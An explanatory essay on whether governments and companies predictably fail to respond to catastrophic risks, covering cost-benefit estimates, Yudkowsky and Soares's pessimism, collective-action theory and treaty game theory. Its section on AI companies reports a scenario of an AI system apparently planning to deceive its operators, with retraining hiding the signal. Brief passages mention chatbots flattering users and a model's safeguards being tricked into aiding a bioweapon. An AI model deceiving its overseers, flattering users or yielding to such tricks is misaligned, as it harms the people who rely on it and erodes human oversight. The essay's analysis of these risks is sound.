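# Whether institutional failure to respond to large risks is predictable

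## What counts as a large risk, an adequate response and a predictable failure

Governments, companies and international bodies act in time against some dangers that could kill a large part of humanity, but not against others. Economists, political scientists and researchers on existential risk disagree about whether the failures follow a pattern that anyone could state in advance. The dispute is most active today over artificial intelligence, but most cases with known outcomes involve other risks, such as pandemics, ozone depletion, asteroids and nuclear weapons. People who agree about what happened in these cases can still disagree about whether failure is predictable, because they mean different things by "failure" and "predictable".

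### The basic terms

A large risk is a risk of catastrophe on a global or civilisational scale. This includes existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and the Alignment Forum's entry *existential risk* quotes his definition. A large risk need not be existential, just as a flood can shut every shop in a town for a year without emptying the town permanently.

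The two can differ widely in probability. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at only 0.1%, since survivors might rebuild even if it took them millennia. The boundary between the two is also somewhat unclear. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to", and asks among other things whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. The answer matters little for what follows, because a government has ample reason to prevent either kind of catastrophe.

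The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* follows sociologists in using "institution" to mean a complex social form that reproduces itself, such as a government, a university or a business corporation. A hospital, for example, continues to exist as its doctors and porters leave and others take over their roles under the same rules. Governments are a special case because part of their job is to organise other institutions. So when a company ignores a danger that its own product creates, there may be two failures to explain, the company's and the regulator's.

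A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying, even if they did not help pay for it. Economists usually add that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Protection against a global danger works the same way, because a country that stops a pandemic at its source also protects countries that spent nothing.

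Public goods tend to produce collective action problems, in which each party does best by leaving the work to others, so all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose Bob and Sally would each value a local radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same is true for her, so neither pays for the station.

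A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that shows a danger is real but falls short of catastrophe. For example, a faulty socket might scorch the wall without setting the house on fire. The best-known global example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

### What failure is measured against

An institution's response to a risk is adequate if it reduces the risk at least as far as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify, given what the institution could have known, and a failure if it does less. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a response was adequate, since someone who never wears a seat belt may still drive home safely every night for forty years.

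Shulman and Thornley state that standard most clearly in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They ask what the United States government should spend by the method its agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. They set aside a familiar argument for spending heavily on existential risk, which appeals to the vast number of people who might live in the future. They do so partly because many people reject its premise and partly because it would justify extreme sacrifices by everyone now alive, which no democratic government could impose for long.

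They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. A constant risk that adds up to 17% over a century is about 1.85% per decade. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

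Shulman and Thornley next estimate the cost of a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, steps to lower the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. The total is just under $320 billion over ten years, though they allow for $400 billion. They assume the package would lower the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

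They price that reduction using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 is $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

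The rest is multiplication:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so a cut of 0.1 points in its probability lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year shrinks it to $646 billion.
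5. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share is worth $517 billion.

The package passes at a cost of $400 billion even if we give no weight to foreigners or people born later. Most of the inputs are conservative, and more favorable ones change the result a great deal.

| Cut in risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Who counts | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
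|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | All Americans | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | All Americans | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate of the package's effect. They conclude that the United States is "seriously underspending on preventing catastrophes". For comparison, they estimate that it spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. They also report that COVID-19 did little to raise spending on preventing future pandemics.

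The 0.1-point cut in risk is the most obvious target for criticism. Shulman and Thornley concede that they have no room to defend the figure fully. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This illustrates the assumption but adds no evidence for it. The strictest version of the calculation leaves little margin, because a cut of 0.07 points would bring the benefit to Americans now alive below $400 billion. The spending is also out of proportion to the risks. More than nine-tenths of the itemised cost is for pandemics, while more than half of the estimated risk comes from AI. The package has about $10 billion for AI, and there is little evidence from past spending of this kind to show what it would achieve.

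Lower estimates of the risk make the assumption harder to accept. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) gave a 0.85% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span by 2030, and a 0.01% chance of extinction by then. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies the same method to the tournament's results. The chance of an event that kills 5 billion lies between the two figures, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points would have to remove more than a ninth of that risk, and possibly more than all of it. The post therefore values proportional cuts instead. Removing 1% of the catastrophic risk up to 2050 would be worth about $44 billion to the United States, so a $400 billion package would pay for itself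 if it removed about 9%. The author admits to not having checked the calculations, and the forecasts of AI risk are now old. Even so, spending more would be justified at much lower odds, provided that effective measures exist.

The result of a separate calculation about AI alone depends largely on that proviso. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) derives a rule in which the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, how big the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives relative to a year's consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the best ratio is 1.8%. He then ran 10 million simulations with widely varying assumptions, again giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national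 income a year, but in 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

Inaction therefore counts as a failure only if the institution could have done something that was worth its cost. This is fairly easy to show for pandemics, because the argument can rest on past frequency. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, and their pandemic measures cost slightly less than that. The same argument about AI depends far more on judgement.

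Whether a response is adequate also depends on whose benefits count. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would fail the strict test for the United States alone but pass it for a group of countries that shared the cost. The method may also work less well for risks this large. According to an American Economic Association summary, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that each possible catastrophe changes how much it is worth paying to avert the others, so governments should weigh them all together, which conventional analysis seldom does.

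### Three meanings of "predictable"

A claim that failure is predictable may mean only that failure is more common than success. Supporting that claim requires a fair count of cases, including the dangers that institutions handled so well that few people remember them.

Calling failure predictable may also mean that when it will occur can be worked out from a stated mechanism. The story of Bob and Sally, for example, implies that nobody builds the radio station at a price of 150, but that at a price of 90 either of them would rather pay for it alone than go without. Such a mechanism predicts successes as well as failures, so it can be wrong about either.

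In the most demanding sense, a failure is predictable if someone can name it in advance and tell it apart from the cases that will go well. The evidence for this is a record of dated forecasts, including the wrong ones.

Failure can be common without being predictable in either of the other ways. Suppose seven of a town's last ten building projects finished late. A clerk who knows this can reasonably expect the next one to be late too. But a permit delayed one project, the builder's bankruptcy another and a wet spring a third, and the seven have nothing in common that would help the clerk tell when to expect trouble. Nobody identified in advance the three that finished on time, either. The clerk has good reason to allow extra time for the next project but doesn't know what to fix.

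### Four views

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write on the dangers of advanced AI, are the best-known proponents of the view that institutions fail at such tasks by default and usually keep failing after the failure is exposed. A second view, which draws on the economists Mancur Olson and Scott Barrett, is that incentives determine which risks get a response. Stefan Schubert and Matthew Barnett argue that societies do act once a danger becomes visible, and that forecasts of disaster tend to leave this out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, represents the view that a poor response may still be enough. The next four sections give the case for each view, and later sections test the points of disagreement.

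## The view that institutions fail by default and keep failing

Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000, and Soares is now its president. They and their colleague Rob Bensinger believe that AI much more capable than humans will probably kill everyone, because nobody knows how to align it (give it goals that people would endorse). Their low opinion of institutions is a separate claim, since someone could think alignment is easy and still expect governments to mishandle the next pandemic.

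### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky set out the claim in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He mainly argues against waiting for a clear sign that human-level AI is near before starting work on its dangers. He doubts there will ever be a sign that everyone accepts. Towards the end, he predicts that the people waiting for one would handle it badly.

Yudkowsky's example is a country that uses a nine-digit number (evidently the US Social Security number) as the password to everyone's bank accounts and credit applications. One day a hundred million of the numbers leak. Yudkowsky expects the country to carry on much as before rather than adopt something safer, because a country that could respond sensibly to the leak would have seen that the scheme was a bad idea and never adopted it. His law of continued failure says that when a system fails "massively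 and obviously", the next shock won't make it start acting intelligently.

Yudkowsky argues that people who are wrong about many things at once don't know which of their beliefs to correct after a shock. High stakes also help less than one might hope. He accepts that paying people in experiments reduces their overconfidence and political bias, but it doesn't eliminate either, and cash is a much clearer incentive than a disputed danger to everyone. He also borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison that if we learned aliens would land in thirty years, sensible people would start preparing now. Yudkowsky argues that people who would do nothing about a landing in thirty years will not respond well when an uncertain signal suggests five.

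The closest he comes to data is his recollection of MIRI's donors. People who gave one year tended to give the next, while those who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to a year later. Some did start giving, including students who waited until they had good jobs. This suggests that people who delay tend to keep delaying, but it isn't evidence of what they do after a shock.

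Yudkowsky allows one exception. A shock can fix a system that already does most of the important things well and fails at only one or two steps. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares give the example of Apollo 1, whose three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. NASA's engineers knew the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They changed their methods, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are far below this standard, because nobody can trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in the same way.

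The exception makes the law more plausible but harder to use. NASA had put a crew into pure oxygen with flammable materials around them. The crew couldn't open the hatch without first venting the cabin, and the vent controls were behind the fire. An observer who knew only this might have called it a massive and obvious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares count NASA as nearly competent, but they know how the Moon landings turned out. Anyone using the law to make a prediction has to judge, before the shock arrives, how close an institution is to doing its job properly, and Yudkowsky offers no way to measure that.

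The law also assumes that a shock leaves the same people in charge with the same incentives, which is often untrue. After a flood, voters may remove a minister, or insurers may refuse to cover a town until it builds a levee, even if nobody there has learned anything from the flood.

### What Yudkowsky expects inside an AI company

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He measured dignity by how much people improve humanity's odds of survival. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) calls the announcement "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke but adds that Yudkowsky's pessimism has not changed since.

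Yudkowsky predicted how a leading company, DeepMind in his example, would treat a sign of danger. In his scenario, a researcher looks inside a large AI system and finds hints that it might be planning to deceive its operators. The warning is highly speculative, since nobody can read most of what goes on inside the system. Managers ask what they should do. The researcher has no answer, because spotting a plan to deceive doesn't reveal how to build a system that won't make one. The managers can't be certain that the intention is real or that the system would act on it, rivals are close behind, and nothing would help anyway if the gloomiest people are right. So they carry on, and the warning signal soon disappears.

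Yudkowsky doesn't explain that last step. Perhaps further training removes the visible sign and leaves the cause in place. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in the book's supplement that companies retrain a model until unwanted behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong. Their example is chatbots' tendency to flatter users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide.

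The managers in this story don't have to be incompetent, and Yudkowsky even calls their reasons for going ahead "totally reasonable". The story depends on weak evidence, the lack of a known fix, and competition, so it could come true even at a well-run company. This mechanism is different from the law of continued failure. If a cheap fix existed, or if the company had no rivals, the same managers might well act on the same warning.

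Yudkowsky also argues against two obvious ways that failure might be avoided. He says fear doesn't make people more reasonable, and warns against expecting a sudden shock to make managers or officials give up bad decisions for the careful ones the problem requires. He also says that if one company holds back, another just takes the lead. In 2022 he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

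Yudkowsky developed the second claim in 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut DeepMind down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies, and Nvidia would still sell every chip it could make. Yudkowsky contrasts this with climate change, where stopping one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

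That is a good argument against relying on one company's restraint, but it doesn't make restraint worthless. A delay can be useful if someone uses it to work on alignment or draft a treaty. A company that stops and explains why also gives regulators a reason to look at its rivals, which a quiet resignation wouldn't do.

### The argument from COVID-19

Soares proposed a practical test of how governments respond to a warning. In early 2021 he advised members of the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, to work on governments' handling of biological risks as practice for AI. In October 2022, posting as So8res, he gave his verdict in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

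1. COVID-19 was a warning shot about pandemics. By his figures it cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
2. One obvious response was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new abilities and can make a pathogen more dangerous.
3. A ban should have been easy. Governments often fund the work themselves, few scientists do it, and no large industry profits from it.
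4. Governments agreed on neither a ban nor anything better, despite efforts to persuade them.
5. Restraining AI is much harder, because the profits are enormous and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
6. So governments probably won't restrain AI after a warning shot either.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in 2025. They added that even a remote chance that a laboratory had caused millions of deaths was reason enough for a ban, so nobody had to settle where the virus came from. Most replies to Soares accept his account of what governments did about this research, which a later section covers, but dispute the conclusions he draws from it.

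Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another even if the first is objectively harder. Governments are large and varied, and COVID-19 is only one case. He asked for the best examples of governments acting sensibly on problems that resemble AI, and offered the ban on biological weapons and the repair of the Y2K computer bug as candidates.

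In the discussion that followed, a commenter called Mau gave a better example. Nuclear weapons have spread very slowly, although governments have much stronger reasons to want them than gain-of-function research. Another commenter, LawrenceC, answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could coerce smaller states. Mau replied that Kokotajlo's point still stands, since governments managed the harder task but not the easier one. Kaj Sotala recalled a less encouraging conclusion from the researcher Anders Sandberg, that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Armies found chemical weapons of limited use, and industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but plenty of people want advanced AI.

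The more likely a capable government was to pass the ban, the more its absence should change anyone's mind. If someone thought before the pandemic that governments were equally likely to be hopeless or capable at such tasks, and that hopeless ones would fail to pass the ban 95% of the time and capable ones 20% of the time, its absence raises the probability that they are hopeless from 50% to 83%. But if capable governments would also have failed 60% of the time, perhaps because few voters asked for a ban, the probability rises only to 61%. Mau and a commenter called Vaniver ended up close to this position. Vaniver held that failure at something that seems easy must be some evidence about something that seems hard. Mau agreed, but thought it much too weak to show that policy probably can't deliver what AI requires.

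The ban may also have been harder to achieve than Soares supposed. Another reader had heard of no effective altruist project aimed at one, which casts doubt on the "valiant effort" Soares described. Fabian Schimpf suggested that governments may not have seen a warning shot. The official account was that the virus had spread from animals, and a ban on laboratory work would have contradicted it. Bensinger answered that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which would help against both natural and engineered viruses. He added that going from a possible laboratory leak to a definite one is a much smaller leap than going from a misbehaving chatbot to a superintelligence, an AI that outthinks humanity as a whole. He saw little hope of governments making the larger leap if they can't make the smaller one.

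This is the strongest part of the case, because a warning shot from AI would probably be ambiguous too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. The AI companies could blame the terrorist and offer to build a more capable system for defence. Or they could say that the safeguards failed because the model was too stupid to notice the trick, and that a smarter model would fix this. If an AI is weak enough for people to survive its mistakes, they can also treat it as a different problem from more powerful AI.

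Governments might also see the danger and respond by speeding up AI development. LawrenceC hoped that they would take AI more seriously than COVID-19 because they regard it as a matter of national security. Other readers found this alarming, since a government worried about China might race to build the dangerous system first. One of them, Jacob Cannell, pointed to the atomic bomb, which Western governments built as fast as they could after physicists persuaded them it was feasible.

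Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, thought Soares had picked the wrong audience for a warning shot. Hubinger mainly hoped one would change the behaviour of companies already worried about AI, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected one to bring more alignment research and make it easier to get companies to use the results. Both claims are compatible with what Soares says about governments, but they conflict with Yudkowsky's story about the managers, in which the company has its warning and nobody has a fix to offer. Whether more research beforehand would have produced a fix is partly a technical question, which the record of governments after COVID-19 can't settle.

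Bensinger made a similar point about difficulty in defence of Soares. On his account, Soares thinks AI is harder than anything governments have ever managed, including nuclear weapons, Y2K and asteroids, and never argued that governments fail at everything because they failed on COVID-19. To succeed, advocates would have to get some government to perform better than any government in history. The pandemic was probably their best chance to show that they could, and they didn't even get a government to perform as well as governments had on earlier problems.

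This answers Kokotajlo, because past successes are weak evidence if AI is harder to handle than any of those cases. But it also makes COVID-19 weaker support for the conclusion than it first seemed, and leaves the conclusion depending mostly on the claim about AI. Yudkowsky has tried to support that claim by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Few countries could mine uranium or build the centrifuges to enrich it, and bombs didn't make their owners rich. AI produces more wealth as it becomes more powerful, up to a point of disaster that nobody can locate in advance. Against this, Mau noted that only a few countries control key steps in making advanced chips, so for some years a handful of governments could limit what everyone else builds.

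### From predicting failure to campaigning for a halt

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on research and on building a community around it. In 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would come first. MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

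MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. It had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees how likely AI was to cause doomsday. Bourgon admitted that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year. Listening commits senators to little, so their interest doesn't refute the law of continued failure, but MIRI had been too pessimistic about the first stage.

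Yudkowsky and Soares made the same demand to a wider audience in their 2025 book. According to Kraus, the proposed treaty would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. In the supplement, they also give warning shots a larger role than Soares did in 2022. They still write that "Humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", but they think a small AI disaster could lead to a ban if the right people were ready for it. Their precedent is the American invasion of Iraq. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the September 11 attacks gave them an excuse, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks.

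Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's general claim about shocks would need a book of its own to assess. He also thinks that they sometimes assume society will move towards superintelligence without noticing the danger, although job losses, scams and attacks along the way could alarm the public and bring regulation. The supplement gives little evidence against this possibility beyond COVID-19 and what Yudkowsky and Soares call a "collective shrug" at the misbehaviour of AI models so far.

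Campaigning can make sense even when you expect the campaign to fail. Bourgon wrote that MIRI's policy work was very unlikely to save the world, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. If a halt has a 5% chance of saving humanity and alignment research has a 1% chance, someone who wants humanity to survive should work on the halt. The law of continued failure describes how institutions behave without outside pressure, which a campaign tries to supply.

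Still, it's hard to believe the strict form of the law and also expect much from a treaty. If governments couldn't ban the work of a few virologists, they should be even less able to shut down the most profitable research in the world. Yudkowsky now argues for the treaty using the same precedent that Mau used against Soares. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other, because neither side's leaders expected to benefit from a nuclear war. He also reports that some politicians were more sensible than he had been led to believe. After he told supporters of a national ban on new datacentres that an AI could kill them just as easily from abroad, they added limits on chip exports.

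Part of the tension goes away because a halt requires less skill than safe development does. To decide whether a superintelligence is safe, a regulator has to judge arguments that experts dispute, while enforcing a ban mainly requires finding out where the chips are and what people are doing with them. Governments that aren't competent enough to judge safety might still manage to enforce a ban, if they wanted to.

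The weaker law that remains is that institutions waste a warning unless people inside them have prepared for it. This is easier to believe, and it gives MIRI a useful role. But neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has said how much preparation would be enough, so after a disaster either could say that too few people had prepared if governments did nothing, or that enough had if governments acted well.

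## The view that incentives decide which risks get a response

Many economists and political scientists would predict which institutions will prepare for a risk by first asking who bears the burden of a response and who benefits from it. On their account, a government can fail at one task and then succeed at a harder one because its incentives differ, even if it is no wiser. Each country, for example, gets the full benefit of the fuel it burns but bears only part of the climate damage, so sensible leaders can produce a result that none of them wants. *The Tragedy of the Climate Commons* (Sekeris, 2015) argues that the world's failure to stop climate change doesn't come from leaders who are "insane or irrational".

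### Olson's rule

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that self-interested members of a large group will leave the work to others unless someone forces them to help or rewards them separately for helping. This holds even if everyone agrees on the goal and on how to reach it. Social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson's example is that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though patriotism is a powerful motive and everyone needs law and order.

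Suppose a measure against some global danger costs 10 and yields benefits worth 100, which 20 countries share equally. Each country gains 5, so a country that paid for the measure alone would lose 5. No country acts, and together they give up a net gain of 90. If one country is bigger or more exposed and gets 15% of the benefit, it gains 15 for an outlay of 10, so it acts even if no other country contributes. Olson's general rule is that a member has reason to act alone if its share of the benefit is larger than the ratio of the cost to the group's total benefit, which is 10% here.

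Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged". The other 19 countries in the example get benefits worth 85 for nothing, which he describes as the exploitation of the great by the small. If no member passes the threshold, the outcome depends on whether members notice what the others do. A handful of large countries can watch each other and bargain, and Olson thinks they may or may not succeed. In a group of millions, nobody contributes because nobody notices when one member stops contributing.

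Even a privileged group usually gets less protection than it needs. Suppose each further layer of protection costs 10, and the second layer is worth 80 to the group and the third 50. The country with the 15% share gains 12 from the second layer but only 7.5 from the third, so it buys the second and not the third. The third layer would have been worth five times its cost to the group, so the response is inadequate, although it may look like a success to anyone who checks only whether somebody acted.

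Critics dispute Olson's claim that larger groups do worse. The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out in *Paradox of Group Size* that larger groups also have more resources and more potential contributors. Women and Black Americans have built far larger movements than Armenian Americans. If a protest needs fifty committed students, a big university is more likely to have them than a small college. Ostrom writes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that the strict form of Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". That thesis also fits poorly with laboratory games, in which people usually contribute something.

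The rule has an odd implication when the stakes are enormous. Olson noticed that if the members of a movement expect a utopia of infinite value, even a tiny share of it is worth more than their contribution, so a large group can become "privileged", meaning that at least one member would gain by acting alone. The same reasoning applies to avoiding extinction, since the more a country stands to lose, the smaller the share of the total benefit it needs before it is willing to act alone.

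### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

There is no world government to tax countries for protection against global dangers, so countries have to provide it voluntarily. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods mainly by whose efforts determine the outcome.

| Kind of good | What decides the outcome | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The country that does the most | Deflecting an asteroid | Success if one country gains more than the cost |
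| Weakest link | The country that does the least | Eradicating a disease | Success if every country is able and willing to do its part |
| Aggregate effort | The total of what all countries do | Cutting greenhouse gases | Some effort, but too little |
| Mutual restraint | Whether anyone does what all agreed not to do | Banning human cloning | Failure if cheating pays and nobody can punish it |
| Coordination | Whether countries settle on the same standard | A shared language for pilots and air traffic controllers | Success, usually without punishments |

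*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary from the research institute Resources for the Future, imagines an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. A single country would benefit enough from deflecting it to pay the whole cost, so the only real doubt is whether engineers could do it. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains the development of polio vaccines in the same way, because the benefit to the United States alone exceeded the cost. This incentive is missing for new tropical disease vaccines, since the countries that need them most can't pay for the research. In 2000, only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people.

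Eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it, because it can spread again from the last place it survives. The last country has a strong reason to eliminate the disease, since it can then stop vaccinating. If each country would do so once the others had, they only need to coordinate. But if the last one still wouldn't gain, somebody has to pay it or put pressure on it. A willing country may also be too weak to act. The Resources commentary partly blames the survival of polio on troubled places such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

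When the outcome depends on the combined efforts of all countries, each country makes the cheap emissions cuts that benefit it and then stops. Cuts in one country can also raise emissions elsewhere, as heavy industry moves to places with weaker rules. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* adds that the costs of climate action fall mainly on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby against the policy. This fits Olson's theory, because a few companies with a lot to lose can organise more easily than millions of people who would each gain a little.

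Countries rarely have to be forced to follow a shared standard, because a country gains nothing if its pilots can't talk to foreign air traffic controllers. Mutual restraint is harder, because each country would most like to be the only one that doesn't hold back. An agreement therefore needs a punishment that hurts the cheat and that the other countries would carry out. Barrett's chapter uses the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. If cleaning up is worthwhile for each country only when the other does it too, each can credibly threaten to stop. Credible threats are harder to make as more countries join, because the others may harm themselves more than the cheat if they all stop cooperating. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, many other countries went ahead without it.

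Barrett thinks treaties can change countries' incentives by restricting trade with countries that stay out or compensating poorer countries for joining. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did both, while Kyoto gave countries little reason to join or comply. Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, accepts this comparison but asks why governments wrote such different treaties. One likely reason is that the ozone-damaging chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes, while clean energy cost much more than fossil fuels at the time. If so, Montreal was the better treaty partly because it addressed an easier problem, and good drafting alone won't make a treaty work when the problem is hard.

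### Where restraint in AI fits

Limiting AI development looks like a problem of mutual restraint, since each developer may want the others to stop while it carries on. But whether a treaty would need punishments depends on how dangerous each side thinks AI is.

Suppose two countries can each build an advanced AI. A country gains 10 if it alone builds one and 5 if both do. Each country loses 100 in a disaster, whoever causes it. In the milder case, the chance of disaster is 5% if one country builds and 5.5% if both do. In the more dangerous case, the chances are 20% and 22%. The table gives one country's expected result.

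| Who builds | Milder case | More dangerous case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country | +5 | −10 |
| Only the other country | −5 | −20 |
| Both countries | −0.5 | −17 |

In the milder case, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Both end up with a payoff of −0.5, although each would have had 0 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a ban would work only if countries were punished for breaking it. In the more dangerous case, a country does best to hold back if its rival does, because building would put its own people at too much risk. It builds only if it expects the other to build. If both governments believe they are in this second case, they mainly need inspections and some trust.

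But suppose one government believes the milder figures and the other believes the more dangerous ones. The first will build whatever the other does. The second foresees this and builds too, since −17 is better than −20. The outcome depends on whoever is least worried, which makes restraint a weakest-link problem. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that one careless developer could kill everyone.

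Alignment research belongs in a different class, closer to a single best effort, because if someone finds a reliable way to align AI and publishes it, every developer can use it. A company may see building the AI itself the same way if it expects to succeed safely and then protect everyone from careless rivals. That belief gives it a reason to hurry, whereas a ban would require it to hold off.

In a review, Anomaly questions whether a ban on a technology is a public good at all. Barrett counts international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods. Anomaly replies that many people have no informed opinion about these technologies, and that what people collectively want may differ from what a moral theory calls desirable. The same objection applies to AI. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is safe, or expects it to cure their illness, would see a ban as a loss,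 and better enforcement wouldn't change their mind.

### Why a country can fail on its own

Shulman and Thornley's estimates are a problem for an explanation based only on rivalry between countries. If their package is worth more to Americans alive today than it costs, the United States should buy it without waiting for other countries, just like the country with the 15% share. Free riding by other countries can't explain why it hasn't, so the explanation must be domestic.

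In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson argues that taxpayers, consumers and people who want peace barely organise, despite being huge groups, because each person's effort makes almost no difference. He calls them the "forgotten groups". People who want protection from the next pandemic are an even larger group with the same difficulty, which may be part of the reason institutions fail to respond to that risk.

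In 2017, soon after his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky gave a fuller account in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. An inadequate equilibrium is a bad state of affairs that persists because no one can gain by departing from it alone. Yudkowsky gives three main causes.

One reason institutions fail is that the people who make a decision may gain nothing from getting it right. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example in *Inadequate Equilibria* is the Bank of Japan, which in his view kept money too tight for years and cost the country an enormous amount of growth. The bank's governors didn't get rich if the economy grew, and an outsider who spotted the mistake couldn't profit by correcting it.

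Institutions may also fail to respond because someone with the right information can't prove it. The standard example in economics is a used car. The seller knows the car is sound, but sellers of bad cars claim the same thing, so buyers won't pay the full price and owners of good cars keep them. An engineer who warns that a dam is about to fail has a similar problem if cranks and contractors looking for work send similar letters.

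Finally, everyone may be stuck in a bad arrangement that they could only leave together. Researchers want to publish in prestigious journals because universities hire people who have published there, and the journals stay prestigious because the best researchers send them their work. A young scientist who switches to a better journal when others don't may lose the chance of a job. This can happen even when everyone involved is sensible and understands how the system works.

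Explaining failures by incentives leads to different predictions from explaining them by general incompetence. If people were just bad at thinking, they should make obvious mistakes even where correcting them would make someone rich. Yudkowsky thinks the prices of widely traded shares are very hard to beat, because anyone who finds an error can profit by trading on it until it disappears. He expects large errors to last where no such reward exists. The remedies also differ, because replacing incompetent officials with clever ones should help if incompetence is the problem but will do little if the new officials face the same rewards.

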